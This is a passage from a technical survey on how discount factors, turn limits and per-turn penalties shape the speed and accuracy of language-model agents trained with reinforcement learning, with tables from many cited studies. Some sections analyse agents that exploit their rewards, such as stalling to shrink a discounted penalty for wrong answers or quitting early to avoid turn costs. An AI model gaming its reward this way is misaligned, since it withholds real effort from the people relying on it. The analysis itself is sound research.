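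*LatentGym* (2026), a testbed for agents that learn across related tasks, also includes an example of a model that already knows binary search. In a game with numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model said before its first guess that it would use binary search, then guessed 500, followed by 750. Liu and colleagues write that their agent "discovers" binary search at γ = 0.9, but the agent uses the method's name, which suggests that it may have learned the method in pretraining. If so, the later training taught it to apply a familiar procedure reliably, which is easier than inventing one from rewards. An unfamiliar search problem would be a stronger test of what agents can learn through discounting.

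*Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance* (2025) includes a game called *Guess My Number*, in which the agent guesses a number from 0 to 10,000. After each guess, the agent learns roughly how far off it was, and these hints get more accurate over the 15 turns. A correct guess at turn t earns 100/t, so guessing correctly on the second turn earns half as much as on the first. This rewards speed without a discount, but the experiment doesn't test how the agent behaves when speed isn't rewarded.

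### Experiments that vary γ on other tasks

*Back to the Definition* (2026) reports results for a range of γ values on two common agent benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop asks the agent to find and buy a suitable product in a simulated online store.

| γ | ALFWorld score | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 79.2 |
| 0.95 | 96.4 | 78.1 |
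| 0.97 | 96.9 | 80.5 |
| 0.99 | 96.9 | 81.0 |

Higher values of γ generally did better, the opposite of the result in the guessing game. *Back to the Definition* suggests this is because early steps may get too little of the final reward when γ is low. The signal can thus be weak either when γ is very close to 1, because differences in speed are hard to detect, or when γ is low, because the reward for eventual success barely reaches the start of a long task. Halving never takes more than six turns, so a low γ hardly weakens the signal for a good guessing agent.

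The differences in the table are small, though, and some may be noise. In the same study, raising λ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the WebShop score from 82.8 to 77.3, and raising λ further to 0.95 brought the score back up to 81.2. The sweep also does not reach γ = 1, and it measures performance rather than the number of turns. *ProCredit* tested γ = 1 and found it better than 0.95 on tool-use tasks.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) varies a different discount, which applies between successive attempts at the same task rather than between turns. A lower value gives an early attempt less credit for what it contributes to later ones. The best value depended on the task, and intermediate values such as 0.6 worked best on WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These results concern how much an agent should explore before its next attempt, so they provide little evidence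 about finishing a single attempt quickly.

### Rewarding each question for what it rules out

More direct support for the weak-signal explanation comes from Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*. Their agent has to identify a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking questions in ordinary language, for example about whether the number is even or lies in a certain range. Another language model answers truthfully. The main reward for each question is the share of the remaining candidates that the answer eliminates:

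r = (candidates before − candidates after) / candidates before.

If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for a share x of the candidates, the question eliminates a share 2x(1−x) of them on average. This share is highest, at 0.5, when x = ½, while a question that splits the candidates 25 to 75 eliminates 0.375. The immediate reward at every turn therefore favors halving the candidates. The method compares each question's reward with those of other attempts at the same turn and doesn't add rewards from later turns.

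Nath and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with one trained using GRPO, which gave each attempt a single score. Their agent learned faster, solved more games and asked fewer questions that eliminated nothing. In their example game, the GRPO agent got stuck asking such questions, much as the γ = 0.999 agent of Liu and colleagues wasted a turn guessing 39. Nath and colleagues also prove that when choices of different value can lead to the same total return, a score based only on that total cannot fully recover the value of each question.

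The comparison supports the idea that turn-by-turn feedback can teach an agent to ask efficient questions without a discount on the final reward. But the training reward also included a penalty for repetition and a bonus for solving the game efficiently, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent rewarded only for success would learn to ask such questions.

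## Learning fast search from undiscounted rewards

Nath and colleagues rewarded each question separately. A single undiscounted score for the whole attempt doesn't favor efficient strategies over slower ones that succeed as often, if the score depends only on success and the turn limit is loose. Training may still produce a fast agent, but the agent has no incentive to stay fast.

An agent can learn an efficient strategy from a single undiscounted score if the length of the attempt affects that score. A developer can put γ into the score, as Ayoub and colleagues do, lower the turn limit, cut attempts off at random, or subtract a penalty for each turn.

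### Tight turn limits

With a limit of H turns and a reward of 1 for success, the expected return is F(H), the probability of having succeeded by turn H. With a discount instead of a limit, it is a weighted sum of all the values F(1), F(2) and so on. In the 1-to-50 guessing game, the three strategies compared earlier win the following shares of games.

| Turn limit | Halving | Random possible number | Counting upward |
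|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 20% |
| 6 | 100% | 56% | 12% |
| 5 | 62% | 39% | 10% |

A 10-turn limit heavily penalizes counting upward, but without discounting, every strategy that always finishes within 10 turns still earns the same return. One such strategy guesses 10, 19, 27, 34, 40, 45, 49 and 50 in turn until the reply is "lower", then counts upward through the last gap. It wins every game but averages 6.74 guesses, almost two more than halving the remaining range each time.

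Six turns is the lowest limit at which an agent can always win, and it leaves little room for slow search. Any strategy that always wins within six turns averages at most about 5.1 guesses, compared with 4.86 for halving. With a limit of five, no strategy can find more than 31 of the 50 numbers (62%), and only strategies that fill the first five levels of the decision tree find that many. An agent can do this even if it opens with 16, although the 19 numbers it misses are then all above 16.

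To choose the limit of 6, a developer has to know how fast the best strategy is. For web searches this is usually unknown, and it differs from question to question. If the limit is tight enough to force efficiency on a question that needs two searches, the agent can't answer one that needs ten.

Liu and colleagues write that earlier projects with GRPO tuned the turn limit to get efficient agents, and they cite *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), but this doesn't quite describe that project. Xue and colleagues trained models at γ = 1 to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. They started with a limit of five turns to bound the length of attempts and the amount of computation, and they don't present it as a way to get speed. They raised the limit to ten when responses stopped getting longer. Allowing more turns improved scores on the MATH500 problems but had no clear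 benefit on the competition problems of AIME24.

Other developers also start with a low turn limit and raise it, mainly to make learning easier. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with many turns led to redundant actions and eventually caused training to collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that research questions using text and images, explains that extra turns early in training mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

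A short turn limit can also teach an agent to stop too soon. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compared limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. The agent trained with the 5-turn limit learned quickly but then got worse, and it often quit early in tests that allowed far more turns. The agents trained with longer limits did better on complex sites that required exploration.

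*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the turn limit automatically. It takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful attempts, adds a fixed margin and moves the limit part of the way toward the result. Unfinished attempts score 0. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, this method used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step and had the highest success rates of the methods compared. The agent may still not have found the fastest strategy. If all its successes take 30 turns, the limit settles above 30 and gives it no incentive to speed up.

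*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the lead of trained agents over untrained ones grew with the turn limit. Under tight limits the lead shrank, and on some tasks the untrained agents did better, even though many of the tasks could still be solved within the limit. If training on success had taught agents to make better use of each turn, they should have done especially well when turns were scarce.

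### Cutting attempts off at random

A random cutoff gives undiscounted training exactly the same objective as a discount. Suppose that after every turn the program ends the attempt with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent has done. An attempt that would succeed at turn T earns its reward only if it survives the T − 1 chances of a cutoff before then, which has probability γ^(T−1). The expected undiscounted reward is therefore

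Σ over T of (probability of succeeding at turn T without cutoffs) × γ^(T−1) = J.

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the equivalence between discounting and random cutoffs to a 1970 book by Derman and prove it for rewards of any kind. The proof requires cutoffs that don't depend on the agent's behavior. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant γ may be inaccurate if they do. For example, it would be inaccurate for users who give up sooner after a useless search. The agent also must not know when the cutoff is coming, or it could submit a guess just before.

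Discounting and random cutoffs give the same return only on average. At γ = 0.9, a win on turn 5 always has a discounted return of 0.656. With random cutoffs, it earns 1 about two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, so training needs more attempts to detect the same preference for early wins. But the attempts are shorter, averaging at most 10 turns.

Random cutoffs also behave differently from a discounted score under GRPO. When a whole group would succeed, even a discount of 0.999 in the score creates a strong preference for speed. With random cutoffs at γ = 0.999, most such groups contain no cutoff, so all scores are equal and the model isn't updated. Only groups with a cutoff train the model to be faster, and they become rarer as γ approaches 1. The preference for speed therefore fades gradually, as it does in J.

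Cutoffs can also remove the incentive to stall. If a wrong answer earns a reward of −1 and a cutoff earns 0, an agent that expects to fail gains by waiting, just as it does with a discounted penalty. But if a cutoff also earns −1, waiting has no benefit, because the expected return is 2J − 1, where J is the discounted return when only success is rewarded.

*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) extends the equivalence to other random limits. A reward at turn t is weighted by the probability that the limit is at least t. For example, if the program draws the limit uniformly from 1 to 50, a success at turn t is worth 1 − (t−1)/50 on average. In the guessing game, halving then earns an average of 0.92, guessing random possible numbers earns 0.90, and counting upward earns 0.51. Strategies that always win within 50 turns rank exactly by their average number of guesses,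 which a discount achieves only as γ approaches 1.

A fixed turn limit can also be combined with a discount, and it then restricts how much accuracy the discount can give up. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that the discounted return lies between the success probability and a fixed fraction of it. With turns numbered from 1, the bounds are

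γ^(H−1)·p ≤ J ≤ p.

A policy can therefore beat a more accurate one only if its success probability is at least γ^(H−1) times as high. With γ = 0.95, that fraction is 0.86 for a search agent with four turns and 0.08 for one with 50.

### Charging for every turn

Another way to reward speed is to subtract a fixed cost for each turn. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) derive how this relates to discounting. They model an insect that follows a scent to its source. Suppose that each of the T steps costs 1 and finding the source earns R. With a discount, the expected return is

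E[−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) + R·γ^T] = [(1 + (1−γ)·R)·E[γ^T] − 1] / (1−γ).

The published formula has 1 + R instead of 1 + (1−γ)·R, but this error doesn't affect the conclusion. E[γ^T] is the only quantity on the right that depends on the policy, and its coefficient is positive. Adding the penalty therefore doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the search can end only at the source.

At γ = 1, the return is R − E[T], so the best policy has the lowest average search time. Heinonen and colleagues wanted that policy, but their planning algorithm needs a discount to converge. They tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the shortest average search. They found the discount did not make searches substantially longer than in the undiscounted solution.

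A language-model agent can also stop without succeeding. If success earns 1 and every turn costs c, its undiscounted return is

p − c · (average number of turns over all attempts).

An extra turn is now worthwhile if it raises the success probability by at least c, rather than by a factor of at least 1/γ. Consider again the policy that succeeds 60% of the time in 10 turns and the one that succeeds 80% of the time in 20, and suppose that each policy's failures take as long as its successes. The two policies have the same expected reward when c = 0.02, which is the 0.2 difference in success probability divided by the 10 extra turns.

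The per-turn penalty c gives the agent an incentive to give up when its chance of success is less than c times the number of extra turns. The table shows this for a question that the agent has a 30% chance of answering if it works for 20 turns.

| Reward | Give up on turn 1 | Work for 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Discount, γ = 0.98 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Cost of 0.02 for every turn | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Cost of 0.02 per turn after the first, for successes only | 0 | 0.19 |

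The problem can also affect questions that the agent could learn to answer. Early in training, an agent may succeed only 5% of the time after four turns. With a per-turn penalty of c = 0.02, it gets a higher expected reward by stopping after one turn, so it may never learn to search.

Penalizing length only in successful attempts removes this incentive. The return becomes p·[1 − c·(L−1)], where L is the average length of successes. This matches the earlier approximation to the discounted return, with c in place of 1 − γ, so a small penalty on successes has almost the same effect as a mild discount. The penalty needs a cap, because at c = 0.02 a success after turn 51 would score less than a failure. As with a mild discount, even a tiny penalty can have a large effect in a GRPO group where every attempt succeeds.

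*SearchArt* (2026) uses a more elaborate penalty schedule for search agents. Attempts within a middle range of lengths carry no penalty, longer ones lose reward linearly, and the longest lose it quadratically. This discourages endless loops without making the agent rush, but fast and slow successes within the unpenalized range again earn the same reward.

### What agents learn from correctness alone

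Search agents rewarded only for correct answers tend to search more as training continues, and some of the extra searches are useful. In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a correctness reward and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Accuracy rose from 17.6% to 36.2%, and the average attempt grew from 11.5 to 31 turns.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, looked for unnecessary searching on simpler factual questions. By training step 50, their agent almost never answered without searching. The share of searches made after the agent had enough evidence kept rising and eventually approached 50%.

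Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, measured how often agents search for what they already know. For each search step, they asked the model to answer the same sub-question from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 could have avoided searching in 27.7% of its search steps, and a similar agent called R1-Searcher in 20.2%. Some of these searches were reasonable, since an agent can't be sure in advance that its memory is right. When Search-R1 did skip a search, the information it supplied was wrong 34% of the time.

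### Penalties on all searches

The simplest remedy is to penalize searching, but several attempts have gone wrong. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with the correctness reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the agent had learned to avoid even necessary searches. GRPO's normalization could make this worse. If every attempt at a question fails, their scores differ only because of the search penalty, so the update favors the attempt that searched least.

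*PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that starts with the third search and can grow by up to half with each further search. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who ran the guessing experiment.) They trained the agent with PPO at γ = 1. During the first 40 training steps, the agent learned faster with only the answer reward and the penalty than it did without the penalty. Later its responses kept getting shorter, and performance collapsed after step 100.

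Training remained stable when they added a reward for progress. A separate model estimates the probability f(t) that the attempt will succeed after turn t, and the turn earns

log f(t) − log f(t−1).

At γ = 1, these rewards add up to log f(T) − log f(0), because the terms in between cancel. The total depends on the first and last values of f, not on how many turns the attempt takes. The agent learns which searches help from the progress reward, and learns to prefer fewer searches from the penalty.

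*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tests a milder version on questions about images, multiplying the reward by 0.9 if the agent uses any tool. This is like applying a discount of 0.9 only once. Used alone, the penalty could still produce a "tool-shy" policy, as the paper calls it, which searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge.

### Penalties on needless searches

More recent methods try to penalize only the searches that an agent could have done without. Mo and colleagues have a strong model read finished attempts backward from the answer and mark each step that contributed evidence not supplied by later steps. They then train a smaller model to do the same in one pass. If K steps of a correct attempt are useful and N are redundant, the attempt earns a bonus proportional to

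K / (K + α·N),

where α sets the severity of the penalty. Wrong answers earn nothing, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however many searches it takes. A long search loses no bonus if every step is useful.

Tang and colleagues compare attempts with and without access to the search engine. If the agent can answer a question often enough without searching, they penalize every search in a correct attempt. If it succeeds only with searches, they penalize only searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed. The penalty starts only after accuracy has stopped improving. Questions have to be recategorized throughout training, because the share that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

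In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) ask the agent for a provisional answer after each search. If the answer first becomes correct after n searches, each of those searches receives a reward of about 0.4/n − 0.05, for a total of 0.4 − 0.05·n, and each later search receives a reward of −0.1. The penalty is therefore about 0.05 for a useful search and 0.1 for a needless one.

| Study and test | Reward | Accuracy | Average length |
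|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, BrowseComp | Correctness only | 36.2% | 31.0 turns |
| | Fewer tool calls | 29.4% | 21.2 turns |
| | Useful steps | 35.7% | 26.3 turns |
| Mo and colleagues, HLE-Verified | Correctness only | 33.0% | 9.9 turns |
| | Fewer tool calls | 31.9% | 4.6 turns |
| | Useful steps | 33.4% | 6.6 turns |
| Tang and colleagues, seven question sets | Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 searches |
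| | Penalty on needless searches | 48.7% | 0.97 searches |
| Sun and colleagues, six question sets | Search-R1 | 46.8% | 2.36 searches |
| | Penalty on needless searches | 48.0% | 1.27 searches |

The results of Mo and colleagues are the most informative because their three agents started from the same model. On BrowseComp, rewarding fewer calls cut the number of turns by about a third but lowered accuracy by nearly seven percentage points, whereas rewarding useful steps cut turns by 15% with almost no loss of accuracy. On HLE-Verified, a set of difficult expert questions, rewarding fewer calls halved the number of turns and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Whether rewarding useful steps is worth the added complexity therefore depends on how much of the searching is necessary.

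The other two comparisons are harder to interpret, because the new agents differ from Search-R1 in more than the penalty. Baseline scores also vary between studies. Another agent, HiPRAG, averages 49.8% in the tests of Tang and colleagues and 35.9% in those of Sun and colleagues, which used different scoring and partly different questions. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which rewards necessary tool calls on questions about images, has the same limitation, because it compares its agent with a separately developed one. Its agent was more accurate and made 1.89 calls per search question, compared with 2.54 for the other agent.

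### Rewards that affect searching indirectly

A reward can change how much an agent searches even if it has no term for the number of turns. Wu and colleagues reward a correct answer only if the model was confident in its search queries, meaning that it assigned every token in them a probability above 0.4. Each additional search is another chance to miss that threshold. If each search passes with probability q, independently of the others, a correct answer after n searches is rewarded with probability qⁿ, which has the same form as a discount.

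The method reduced needless searches only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9% of search steps. Errors in steps without a search fell more, from 42.0% to 34.7%, and average accuracy rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. The method was therefore better at preventing missed searches than at saving time. It also failed to teach agents to search effectively from scratch, so Wu and colleagues started from an agent already trained with Search-R1.

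*LexiHorizon* (2026) deliberately rewards more searching. A correct answer earns a bonus of 0.5% per tool call, up to 15% at 30 calls, because a search engine that relies on exact keywords may require many differently worded queries. A fast success therefore scores less than a slow one, even though the reward does not include γ.

In *T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026), the choice between two common measures of search quality had a similar effect. The agent collects passages for another model to answer from, and its only reward is recall, the share of the necessary passages that it returns. In preliminary runs, rewards based on precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, made the agent stop before it had all the evidence. If a question requires four passages and the agent returns only one of them, precision is 100% but recall is 25%. Further searching can't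 raise the precision and may lower it.

Rewarding only recall gives the agent no reason to stop early, so Tsymboi and colleagues limit it to five rounds, each containing several searches. Lowering the limit after training makes the agent faster. With three rounds, its recall approached that of the much larger GLM-5.1 with five rounds, in less than a third of the time.

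## Discounting in question answering, from reasoning tokens to web searches

Researchers have used discounting to get quicker answers to mathematics and web research questions. Mathematics questions need no search, so the model answers in a single response and each reasoning token counts as a step. A web research agent searches over many turns, each of which counts as a step. In experiments where researchers chose γ to protect accuracy, discounting shortened mathematics responses by 13% to 43%, mostly without loss of accuracy. The one direct comparison in web research found a smaller effect, with 5.7% fewer turns.

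### Fewer reasoning tokens on mathematics questions

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, each with and without a discount. They trained and tested the two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). They trained the two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4, on part of the DeepScaleR collection and tested them on four other benchmarks.

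Only reasoning tokens counted toward the discount. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The GSM8K and MATH results are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each, and the others are averages over five evaluations.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount | Change in length |
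|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 | −43% |
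| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 | −21% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 | −22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 | −16% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 | −14% |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. The large gains on AMC 2023 are less impressive than they look because the test has only 40 questions, so ten points is a difference of four questions. On the Olympiad test, both models did slightly worse with the discount.

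Ayoub and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning might generalize better to new problems, but leave the question open. Another possible reason for the gains is that some discounted runs sampled more attempts per question, which gives GRPO a more reliable group average and could help accuracy a little. Shorter responses give a model less text to learn from, so where this mattered, the researchers raised the number of attempts in the discounted run or lowered it in the undiscounted one until both had processed similar amounts of text.

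### Choosing γ to protect accuracy

For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues took the discounted runs that at least matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy and reported the one with the shortest responses. They had tuned the other training settings for the undiscounted run, which if anything favored that run.

Without this selection, the discounted objective could have favored shorter responses even if they were less accurate. Suppose γ is 0.999 and applies to every token. A correct answer of 170 tokens is then worth about 5% more than one of 218 tokens. If a model is 91% accurate with 218-token responses, training would favor 170-token responses as long as accuracy stayed above 87%.

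The results therefore show that for these models some value of γ shortens responses with little or no loss of accuracy, which fits the theorem that a discount factor close enough to 1 prioritizes accuracy. The results don't show that a value picked in advance would do the same. The test scores are still informative, because the researchers selected γ using training accuracy, and accuracy could have fallen on new questions.

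In a separate experiment without the selection, Ayoub and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K at a range of discount factors. Lower discount factors reliably shortened the responses, but the lowest ones also reduced accuracy. They had to raise the length limit from 786 to 1,536 tokens for these runs because the model often reached the original limit. A limit that cuts off many responses penalizes length even at γ = 1, so a tight one would have made the discount's own effect harder to see.

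### When early reasoning loses its credit

An experiment in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* had a much worse outcome. The researchers used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model and could write up to 14,336 tokens per response. They used two separate discount factors, one for the reward for a correct answer and one for a penalty on repeated phrases.

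The table shows results for three values of the first discount factor, with the second fixed at 0.99. The researchers used a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| γ for the correctness reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
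| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

At γ = 0.99, training made the model worse on all four tests. Even at 0.999, the model improved only on MATH-500.

With a lower γ, the model also switched more often from one approach to another, which the researchers measured by counting the word "alternatively". In one example at γ = 0.99, the model is solving an equation of the form p(p(x)) = x and raises one idea after another, dropping each within a sentence or two.

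The researchers attribute this to credit reaching too few of the tokens before the answer. At γ = 0.99, a token 500 positions before the end gets only 0.7% of the final reward. At γ = 0.999, it gets 61%, but a token 5,000 positions before the end gets only 0.7%. A step that makes the solution possible a few thousand tokens later therefore receives almost no credit, and the model has little incentive to persist with it.

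The correctness reward also included a penalty of 10 for reaching the length limit, which was discounted in the same way. At γ = 0.99, a token 1,000 positions before the limit receives only about 0.004% of that penalty, so a lower γ weakened a deterrent against overlong responses. The reward for a correct answer also fell from 2 to 1 as the answer got longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of γ on speed.

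The repetition penalty worked better with some discounting. With γ = 1 for correctness, lowering the penalty's γ from 1 to 0.999 raised the scores on three of the four tests. Nearby tokens cause a repetition, so it helps to keep the penalty close to them, whereas the early steps of a solution can be far from the answer they lead to.

The two studies also apply the discount differently. Ayoub and colleagues lower the score of the whole response, so the first step of a solution gets as much credit as the last. In the PPO experiment, a token gets less credit the further it is from the end of the response.

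The responses also differed in length. At γ = 0.999, a success after 200 tokens keeps 82% of its value, while one after 5,000 tokens keeps less than 1%. A discount that is mild for a GSM8K word problem can therefore be far too strong for a model that reasons over thousands of tokens.

### A mild discount for web research

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test of discounting in agents that search the web. They used the turn-level reward described earlier, γ^(T−t)·R, with γ = 0.995. In their example, the third turn earns 0.99 if the agent succeeds in 5 turns and 0.92 if it succeeds in 20.

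The agent is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It can search Google and Google Scholar, read web pages and run Python code. Chen and colleagues first taught it their research format by having it imitate a larger model's attempts. For reinforcement learning, they kept 4,096 questions that it had answered correctly in one to three of five tries. The agent made 16 attempts at each question, with a limit of 32 turns.

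They compared the discounted agent with one trained by GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the probability of a whole response instead of the probabilities of single tokens. The discounted agent was also trained with GSPO. Apart from the discount, the only difference is that its training drops less than 1% of the examples to even out the batches, so the discount is the likely cause of any systematic difference in the results.

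| Test | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning, no discount | Reinforcement learning, γ = 0.995 | Effect of discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.3% | 28.2% | 28.8% | +0.6 |
| BrowseComp | 34.9% | 38.3% | 37.3% | −1.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.2% | −0.4 |
| GAIA | 68.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% | +1.9 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 65.0% | 67.0% | 71.0% | +4.0 |
| SEAL-0 | 37.8% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 0 |
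| Average accuracy | 45.5% | 48.3% | 49.1% | +0.8 |
| Average turns | 16.45 | 19.13 | 18.04 | −1.09 |

The discounted agent used 5.7% fewer turns than the undiscounted one, and its average accuracy was slightly higher. Compared with training only by imitation, reinforcement learning without a discount added 2.68 turns. The discount removed about 40% of that increase, so the discounted agent still searched more than the agent trained only by imitation.

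With discounting, accuracy fell on the two BrowseComp tests, rose on three others and stayed the same on SEAL-0. Chen and colleagues report margins of error of 0.5 to 2.3 points for the discounted agent. Apart from the gain on Xbench-DeepSearch, the differences are about as large as these margins or smaller, so chance could explain them. The comparison also appears to use only one training run per method.

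The two BrowseComp tests also require the most work. The agent wrote an average of about 376,000 tokens per question on BrowseComp and 81,000 on the Chinese version, compared with roughly 30,000 on each of the others. A discount should reduce accuracy most on long tasks, and the results fit that expectation, but the drops in accuracy are too small to confirm it.

Chen and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. The average training reward rose by 31%, more than accuracy did on the BrowseComp tests, and they take this to mean that the agent also became more efficient. But the discount is so mild that speed can raise the reward only slightly. Even in a success that uses all 32 turns, the average reward per turn is 0.93, so finishing instantly would raise the reward by only 8%. Most of the increase probably came from more correct answers to the training questions.

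The discount also contributed little to the agent's lead over other systems. The researchers used the same data to train a conventional agent, which keeps its full history instead of a running report, and it averaged 36.5% on the six tests. The running report therefore accounts for far more of the improvement than the 0.8 points associated with the discount.

### Why long searches need a mild discount

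With a limit of 32 turns, a discount of 0.995 can reduce the value of a success by at most 14%. A faster policy can therefore earn a higher discounted return than a more accurate one only if it succeeds at least 86% as often. At γ = 0.9, a success on turn 32 is worth 0.04, so a faster policy could earn the higher return with less than a twentieth of the other policy's accuracy.

A strong discount can also discourage the first steps of a long but successful search. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a question. Four succeed in 10 turns, four succeed in 20 turns, and eight fail after 20 turns. The method of Chen and colleagues, which pools all the turns and standardizes their returns, gives these advantages:

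| Discount factor γ | First turn of a 10-turn success | First turn of a 20-turn success | Any turn of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.15 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| 0.995 | +1.14 | +1.04 | −0.87 |
| 0.9 | +0.56 | −0.27 | −0.72 |

At γ = 0.995, training reinforces the opening turns of both fast and slow successful attempts, slightly favoring the fast ones. At γ = 0.9, it makes the opening turns of the slow attempts less likely, even though those attempts found the answer. If answering some questions requires 20 turns, this makes it harder for the model to learn to answer them.

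The table also suggests why the measured effect was small. At γ = 0.995, the gap between a fast and a slow success is 0.10, while the gap between a slow success and a failure is 1.91. Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a mild discount into a strong preference for speed, but only in groups where every attempt succeeds. Chen and colleagues chose questions that the agent usually got right 20% to 60% of the time. Even at a success rate of 75%, all 16 attempts would succeed for only about 1% of questions. Nearly all groups therefore contained both successes and failures, so the preference for speed stayed about as mild as the nominal discount.

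Difficult research questions can also justify a lot of searching. Chen and colleagues tested their trained agent on 200 BrowseComp questions with different turn limits. Accuracy was 15.2% with a limit of 32 turns and 42.5% with a limit of 2,048, though another passage in the paper gives 50.1% for the higher limit. With the higher limit, the agent took about 80 turns on average.

A developer who discounted such attempts at γ = 0.995 would still prefer the longer searches. A success on turn 80 would be worth 0.67, so the longer search would need to succeed only 1.5 times as often to match an agent that answered on the first turn. The measured accuracy was 2.8 times as high. At γ = 0.9, going from 32 turns to 80 would be worthwhile only if it made success at least 157 times as likely.

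Attempts in reinforcement learning stopped at 32 turns, so the agent never experienced 80-turn attempts there, and its willingness to continue must have carried over from shorter ones. Chen and colleagues credit the running report, which keeps the agent's working text about as long on turn 1,000 as on turn 10. They also say that the 32-turn limit encouraged concise research. Both agents in their comparison were trained under a limit, so the 5.7% is the effect of adding a discount on top of a limit.

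### Search agents without an undiscounted comparison

Liu and colleagues trained question-answering agents at γ = 0.9 per turn, a much stronger discount than γ = 0.995. Their questions need few searches, so the total reduction in reward is modest. An agent that searches twice and then answers receives 81% of the reward, about as much as an agent that succeeds in 43 turns receives at γ = 0.995.

The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Before training and without a search engine, it answered 10.2% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets. Training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, raised this to 22.7% without search and 43.7% with it. Adding Natural Questions as a second training set raised accuracy with search to 45.5%.

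These gains measure the benefit of training and of access to a search engine, not the effect of the discount, because every trained question-answering agent in this comparison used a γ of 0.9. Liu and colleagues varied γ only in the number-guessing game. Jin and colleagues had reached an average of 43.1% on the same seven datasets with an undiscounted agent, but they used a larger and older model, so the two results don't show which value of γ is better.

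One of Liu and colleagues' side experiments is more informative about discounting. With a reward of −1 for wrong answers, the agent searched excessively on HotpotQA, but the same reward didn't increase tool use enough on mathematics problems, where the agent could run Python code.

The discount factor was 0.9 for question answering and 1 for mathematics. Stalling reduces the penalty for a wrong answer at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 1, and it raises the expected return only when the agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Even the successfully trained agents answered only 43% to 46% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so stalling could have helped on many questions. Comparing the two tasks gives more support for the stalling explanation than the HotpotQA result alone, but the tasks and tools also differed, and no run combined the −1 reward with γ = 1 on HotpotQA.

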